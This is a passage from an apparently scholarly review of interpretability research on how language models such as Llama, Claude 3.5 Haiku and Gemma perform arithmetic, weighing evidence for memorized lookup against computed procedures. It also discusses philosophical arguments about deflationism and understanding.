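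One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that holds such a causal variable in a non-linear form, though small recurrent networks can. But the restriction needs justification, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal one. In their experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. The restriction also might not rule out the invented carry, because if a network stored the three tens digits along straight lines, the subtraction that defines the carry would be linear for sums below 100.

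When a value appears also matters. A real carry should be present before the answer and help to produce it, but the invented carry exists only once the network has the answer. In Llama's calendar questions, the sum is available several layers before probes can reliably find the month, as it should be if the model uses the sum to work out the month.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, a claim about implementation based on a contrived map is still true, since researchers can use it to control the network, but it may explain very little. An explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to build the map. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed this test when they tried it on sentences with another set.

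The evidence on arithmetic withstands this objection fairly well, though some results do so better than others. Nanda and colleagues compared the Clock network's weights and activity with fixed formulas, so they didn't rely on a flexible map. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix, but a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Feucht and colleagues trained their directions to produce the predicted effects, so their success rates within one task are more open to the objection. Their swaps between sums and months are much less open to it, because they trained the directions for each task separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even one network and one algorithm can have several valid maps between them. A successful map therefore doesn't prove that the variable is only where the researchers found it.

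### Five mechanisms compared

The table applies these criteria to the main cases. "Reuse" means that the same parts serve many problems or several kinds of task.

| Mechanism | Compactness | Intermediate values | Reuse | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network while memorizing | Poor: needs larger weights for a third of the sums than the Clock needs for all | None found | None found | Does badly |
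| Clock network | Five frequencies cover 12,769 sums | Sine and cosine of the combined angle | The same frequencies serve every sum | Nearly 100% on withheld sums |
| Heuristic neurons (Llama3-8B) | 3,200 neurons for 90,601 additions | Partial descriptions of the result, such as a range | Most rules serve many problems | Not tested separately |
| Shared addition neurons (Llama3.1-8B) | 28 neurons in one layer | The sum's position on six circles | Numbers, months, weekdays and hours | Not tested separately |
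| Two paths (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | About 100 pairs of last digits, plus many size features | Last digit and approximate size | Sums, dates and tables of costs | Not tested separately |

The memorizing network is clearly a table and the Clock network is clearly a computation, and every column supports those classifications. They are also the only mechanisms tested directly on new inputs, because researchers chose their training sets. For the three mechanisms in language models, the evidence against a lookup table of whole sums comes from the other columns.

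Some cells in the table are less decisive than they look. The count of 28 neurons is low partly because it covers only one layer. The two Llama rows may also describe overlapping mechanisms, since the models are closely related and layer 18 is among the layers where Nikankin and colleagues found their rules.

No single column is enough to classify a mechanism. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL, which had not been pretrained on text, solved most unseen sums using only the size of the numbers, so success on new inputs doesn't require an exact procedure. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had a compact method with identifiable intermediate values but was unreliable on long carries, so having such a method doesn't guarantee correct answers.

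### A third kind, or an inexact algorithm?

One argument for treating Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" as a third kind of mechanism is that removing one rule usually lowers accuracy without stopping the process, whereas column addition can't continue without its carry step. Another is that a collection of rules works only where enough of them happen to agree, while Gallistel and King require a compact procedure to work for every input in its range.

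Marr complained that running a heuristic program from early artificial intelligence was often the only way to find out whether it could handle a particular case. The same seems true of the rules in Llama3-8B. Its failures were not due to a lack of matching neurons, so we couldn't predict from a complete list of neuron labels which problems it will fail.

The opposing view is that estimating the size of an answer while fixing its remainder is itself an algorithm. Let *s* be the estimate and *r* the exact remainder after division by *m*. The answer is the number with that remainder closest to *s*:

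$$n = r + m\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{s-r}{m}\right)$$

For 36 + 59 in Haiku, *s* is about 92, *r* is 5 and *m* is 10. The fraction is 8.7, which rounds to 9, so the answer is 5 + 90 = 95. This method is always right if the estimate is off by less than half of *m*. An estimate of 89 would be off by 6, so the fraction would be 8.4 and the answer would be 85, which is 10 too low.

On this view, a model's mistakes come from imprecise inputs to a sound method. If the errors in the size estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the method is right about 99% of the time when *m* is 10. With a standard deviation of 4, it is right 79% of the time. Knowing the last two digits raises *m* to 100, and the estimate can then be off by almost 50 without making the answer wrong. Llama's circles with periods of 20, 50 and 100 may therefore add to what the shorter ones provide,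 because they let the method work with a less precise size estimate.

This description could be too broad. Any set of rules that jointly picks out the right answer can be described as "finding the number that satisfies all the constraints", so every such set would count as an algorithm. The description has to predict something that a bare list of rules does not. For addition it does so to some extent, because it predicts that errors will be multiples of 10, which are common in several models, and that researchers can disrupt the answer's last digit and its size separately, as they did in Haiku.

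Division in Llama3-8B fits the algorithmic view much less well. Some of the neurons involved promote several unrelated answers that no formula for size and remainder would group together. "Heuristics" seems a better description, or perhaps even "memorized exceptions". A model need not use the same kind of mechanism for every operation.

For addition, the inexact algorithm looks like the better description, but it still lacks a direct test. Researchers could read a model's estimate of the sum just before the model combines it with the last digit. If the model uses the algorithm, it should answer correctly when the estimate is off by less than 5 and miss by a multiple of 10 when the estimate is off by more. If the errors are unrelated to the estimate, the separate rules would be the better description.

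## What the findings imply for explanations by memorization

The claim that a language model has only memorized its arithmetic is a deflationary explanation, in which success comes from stored text or surface patterns and not from any competence at the task. "Memorized" can mean that the model retrieves whole sums, that it combines stored fragments, or that it does "only pattern matching". These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence bears on them very differently.

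### Whole sums

Models probably don't retrieve whole sums for most addition. A table of five-digit sums would not fit into a model with eight billion weights. A table of two-digit sums would fit, but it wouldn't explain why researchers could disrupt the last digit of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer separately from the answer's size. It also wouldn't explain why Llama3.1-8B can hold the correct total, 30, when it names the wrong month. Models probably do store one-digit sums, though, and some older models may store common two-digit products.

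A newer result counts against the idea that the model looks up answers in a table of unrelated entries. Juan and colleagues looked for a single rotation that turns Gemma4-12B-it's internal state for any result into its state for the next number, such as from 52 to 53. They fitted the rotation only to additions written as text, then applied it unchanged to subtractions and to problems shown as images. It identified the next number in 65% to 70% of the cases they had not used for fitting.

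But this result concerns how Gemma represents an answer rather than how it gets one. Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement of numbers when the model just repeated a number from the prompt, so a lookup table could also produce answers represented this way.

### Stored fragments

There is much more evidence that models combine stored fragments, including the heuristic neurons in Llama and the lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Haiku. This claim does little to show that models don't compute arithmetic, though, because a child who adds in columns also relies on stored fragments. To challenge the claim, researchers would have to show that the apparent fragments all follow from one formula, as the waves in layer 18 of Llama3.1-8B partly do.

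Shabalin and Piotrowski independently zeroed the addition neurons in that layer, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 23.6%, almost exactly what Feucht and colleagues had found. They then examined 87 addition features in a transcoder for the same layer. Of these, 63 wrote in nearly the same direction as a single neuron, and suppressing them lowered accuracy to 75.2%, or to 43.7% at double strength.

The other 24 features also responded to particular sums, but suppressing them had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that they are artefacts of incomplete training. This may be premature, because suppressing all 87 features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, much further than suppressing the 63 alone at normal strength. Either way, a feature can look like a stored fragment without the model depending on it, so the interventions on Haiku's lookup features matter more than the plots of when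 those features are active.

### "Only pattern matching"

Every MLP neuron measures how well its input matches a key, so the Clock network matches patterns. It also did so while it was still memorizing its training sums. No experiment could count against the claim that a model does "only pattern matching" unless whoever makes it specifies which patterns.

Explaining a model's answers by memorization usually seems to mean that the model relies on surface patterns, such as the wording of a problem. This claim can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. In its favour, Naganna and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B solved 21% of multiplication problems written in symbols, 48% in words and 73% in Python code. A model with a general method for multiplying shouldn't do three times as well when a problem is written in code instead of symbols.

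However, the most important late neurons in Llama-3-8B are largely the same in all three formats, and copying their activations from a successful run repairs most failures. Naganna and colleagues report similar trends in the 1B model. In each model, a probe also begins to read most answers at the same layer in every format. The format seems to affect how well the model uses its mechanism more than which mechanism it uses. That sensitivity to format is still a serious weakness, but we wouldn't expect these similarities if the model had learned separate patterns for each format.

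### The parsimony argument

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour, a rule now called Morgan's canon. For example, if a dog could have learned to open a gate by trial and error, we don't need to suppose that it understands latches.

A similar argument about language models starts from their ability to recite long passages word for word, which shows that they store text. Stored sums would explain a right answer to "36 + 59 =", so on this argument we should not also assume a procedure for adding until someone has ruled out memorization.

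Assuming memorization is a reasonable place to start when all we have is the model's answers. But Morgan later added that his canon, which favors explanations by lower mental processes, allows a higher one when there is independent evidence for it. Patching and ablation can provide such evidence that a network computes arithmetic.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related point about whether language models have mental states. Parsimony decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equal, and a simpler explanation can be worse because it tells us less. For arithmetic, we can express this in terms of odds, where *E* is the evidence:

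$$\frac{P(\text{table}\mid E)}{P(\text{procedure}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{table})}{P(\text{procedure})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{table})}{P(E\mid\text{procedure})}$$

Parsimony affects only the prior odds. Suppose someone initially thinks a table is 100 times as likely as a procedure. If three independent findings are each ten times as likely under a procedure as under a table, the procedure ends up ten times as likely as the table. These numbers are invented, and the real findings are not fully independent because many come from the same few models. But if the simpler hypothesis keeps predicting the evidence badly, the evidence will eventually outweigh the initial preference for it.

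Memorization is also not clearly the "lower" process for a network. Maltoni and Ferrara's small transformer learned to add much faster than it memorized random answers, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network memorized its sums first. Which process is easier depends on the task and the training data.

### Is a table the simpler hypothesis?

A hypothesis can be short to state and still require a large mechanism. "The model stored the sums it read" is the same length whether the stored table has a hundred entries or a million.

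The size of a lookup table is not a strong objection to the idea that models memorize short sums. Even a table of three-digit sums would take only about 11 million bits, less than 0.1% of what an eight-billion-weight model can store. Haiku's method also takes up space, since it needs many features to estimate the size of the sum and a small table of last digits. A more serious objection is that, to memorize every three-digit sum, a model would need training text that contains nearly all of the million pairs.

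Reuse across tasks is harder to explain with a lookup table. The model would need separate entries for sums, months, weekdays and hours, yet removing the same 28 neurons damages all four. Overlapping storage might explain the damage, but if the entries were otherwise unrelated, copying the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months shouldn't make the model answer "February".

Memorization also doesn't easily explain the intermediate values, because a table of calendar answers would not need to include a total such as 30. One could add an entry for that total and a step that converts numbers into months, but the hypothesis would then describe a procedure with stored parts, and would no longer be simpler than the hypothesis that the model computes the answer.

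For one-digit sums, which are few and common in text, the comparison comes out the other way, and memorization is a good default explanation.

The condition "until someone has ruled it out" is also too strict for models whose training text is secret. Outside researchers can't show that a particular sum was missing from Haiku's training text. If that were the only way to rule out memorization, no experiment they could run on Haiku would count against it.

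### Telling reliable mechanisms from unreliable ones

Arithmetic is one case in a wider dispute about whether language models understand anything. Some deflationists hold that we should describe these models only in mathematical or statistical terms. Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument.

They imagine a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help her, because that is true whether the diagnosis is good or absurd. A model can also score 95% on a medical test by using shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. She could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify.

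She therefore needs to know about the process inside the model. She might ask whether it responds to the causes of the disease or applies a rule that extends to new cases. Philosophers define understanding by the same criteria, so Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has brought the concept back under another name.

The argument applies to addition too. The term "pattern matching" covers both the memorizing network and the Clock network, but we need to distinguish them to predict whether a network will solve a sum it has never seen.

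They propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has what they call sound circuitry and applies it correctly, and if that circuitry determines the output. Sound circuitry is a set of internal parts whose states correspond to what matters in the task, and which would tend to give correct answers if the model used them.

A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the necessary circuitry, or that the circuitry was inactive, misapplied or outweighed by a less reliable mechanism. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, language models failed at balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

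Something similar may happen when models add. Wen and colleagues used probes to read a column's sum and its carry potential from Qwen3-4B, then corrected the model's answer when it did not match the readings. They report a significant improvement, which suggests that the model had much of the information it needed, although the researchers' program combined the readings in the final step.

Queloz and Beckmann also warn against two inferences that bear on memorization. The first is concluding that a model has no sound method for some problems because one sound mechanism is inactive on them. They cite a study in which twenty searches of GPT-2 found several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient for the same task. The second is concluding that a model lacks competence because it uses a crude heuristic. Haiku's estimate of a sum's size is crude, but it is good enough when combined with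 the last digit.

The warning about heuristics is well supported by the evidence on addition. Queloz and Beckmann go too far elsewhere when they say that Llama's 28 neurons implement a "truly general and reliable algorithm". Feucht and colleagues tested those neurons on sums of numbers up to 100 and on three calendar tasks, and they caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. Queloz and Beckmann also define soundness as a matter of degree, so almost any partly successful mechanism would have some. The definition still needs a threshold for how much is enough.

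### The deflationists' reply

The people Queloz and Beckmann call deflationists include the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, the philosopher Lisa Titus, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025). The label comes from these writers' opponents, and people can object to words like "understand" for different reasons.

Perhaps a deflationist's best reply is to accept the distinction between reliable and unreliable mechanisms but reject the word "understanding". We can say without it that a network solves sums withheld from training, that one set of neurons serves several tasks, and that changing an intermediate value changes the answer.

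The word also suggests things that may not be true of the model. When a person understands a task, we expect them to do it, explain it and spot mistakes in it. Queloz and Beckmann themselves warn against expecting this of language models. They describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", then correctly said the two words don't rhyme. Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition is another example. If so many of the usual inferences fail, technical terms might mislead people less.

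This seems a good argument about vocabulary, but it doesn't support the claim that models have memorized their arithmetic. A deflationist who accepts that some mechanisms retrieve whole answers and others work them out has to look at the evidence for each task. Saying that everything a model does is matrix multiplication doesn't show which mechanism a task uses, because it is true of both kinds of mechanism.

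### What people retrieve

Human arithmetic casts doubt on another assumption of the deflationary argument, that retrieving an answer shows less competence than working it out. Psychologists widely believe that adults retrieve the answers to small sums (up to 10) from long-term memory. On this account, which draws on work by Ashcraft and by Siegler and Shrager, a child who solves 3 + 4 often enough comes to associate the problem directly with 7.

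*Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* describes how children usually start by counting on their fingers and then discover shortcuts, such as counting up from the larger number. They use several methods during the same period before retrieval from memory and that shortcut come to dominate.

Fayol and Thevenot are among the psychologists who dispute the retrieval account for very small sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue that adults solve sums of numbers from 1 to 4 by counting so quickly that they are not aware of it. Their main evidence is that the time people took on problems of the form *n* + 1 rose by 28 milliseconds per step in the very small range, compared with 7 milliseconds for somewhat larger numbers. Counting would explain the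 steeper rise, because each step takes time.

Chen and Campbell, who defend retrieval, argue that interference between stored facts could also make larger sums slower. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that interference should also slow the next group of sums, but times did not rise for sums from 7 to 10 outside the very small range. They also object that Chen and Campbell left out problems with sums of 9 and 10, which weaken the case for interference.

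Brain imaging has not settled the question. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that a region of the parietal cortex responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older, and presents this as a sign of automatic counting. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* describes the debate over addition as unresolved.

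Even if adults do retrieve 3 + 4 from memory rather than count, we still say they know how to add, because they can use the answer in a longer sum and can count if their memory fails. By the same standard, Haiku can still know how to add when it relies on a stored fact about 6 and 9, since it uses that fact in many different sums. A model that could only recite whole sums would not meet this standard.

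The comparison with a person is limited because someone who can't remember an answer can take more time and work it out, while a model that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers and can't take more time unless it writes out steps.

The dispute also affects how much weight to give Haiku's mistaken account of its own method. Most children over 10 report that they retrieve the answers to small sums without counting. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, many of those reports are wrong for very small sums, at least once counting has become automatic. A mistaken report of how one adds is therefore not good evidence that one can't add.

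### Newer and larger models

Much of the evidence against memorization comes from Llama models with about eight billion parameters and from Haiku, a small model from 2024. Rai and colleagues used only Llama for arithmetic because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens, which makes a circuit harder to isolate. Naganna and colleagues chose their three Llama models for the same reason. The best-understood mechanisms may therefore be typical of models that encode a number like 36 as a single token.

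Juan and colleagues' work on Gemma4-12B-it is a rare detailed study of arithmetic in a model released in 2026. They turned off the model's written reasoning and used only problems with answers from 0 to 99 that it solved correctly. Their swaps between answers like 52 and 57 showed that Gemma already holds information about the second digit when it writes the first. When the model produces the second digit, attention retrieves this information from the earlier position, and the information begins to affect the choice of digit around layer 45 of 48.

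Juan and colleagues reproduced the main results in Ministral-3-14B, so they are not specific to Gemma. But the results are little evidence for or against memorization, because a model that retrieved a stored sum could also have the whole answer before writing its first digit. Gemma, the newer model, also depends much less on periodic directions than Llama does, and its multiplication is more spread out across the layers. We know less about how Gemma computes an answer than about how it represents one.

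Researchers know even less about the largest models. Queloz and Beckmann accept that these are too complex to reverse-engineer in full, and they treat the findings from small models as proof that transformers can learn general procedures. They also cite theoretical reasons to expect larger networks to generalize better. For example, a larger network is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution during training, and simple solutions make up a larger share of the parameter settings that fit its training data. Sato's multiplication results fit this expectation, but a larger model can also store larger tables of memorized answers. Only tests on the largest models can show which effect matters more for a given kind of problem.

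### Other tasks

The findings on addition refute the claim that language models can only retrieve, since one clear counterexample is enough. They don't show how often models do something better than retrieval. Addition is an unusually favourable case because a short rule covers every sum, training text contains many examples, and each answer is exactly right or wrong.

Other tasks, unlike arithmetic, have no rule for working out the answer. A model can't work out from the name "France" that the country's capital is Paris, so it has to store that fact and retrieve it, as a person does.

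Many tasks fall between these cases, and the results vary. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a pregnant patient's symptoms and had it suggest what else to ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, and the attribution graph showed that this suggestion depended on features for preeclampsia, a disorder the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

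Queloz and Beckmann also describe a version of GPT-2 trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. It classified reviews reliably, but it relied on actors' names that happened to be correlated with positive or negative reviews in the data. Replacing a name with one correlated with the opposite verdict often reversed the model's answer.
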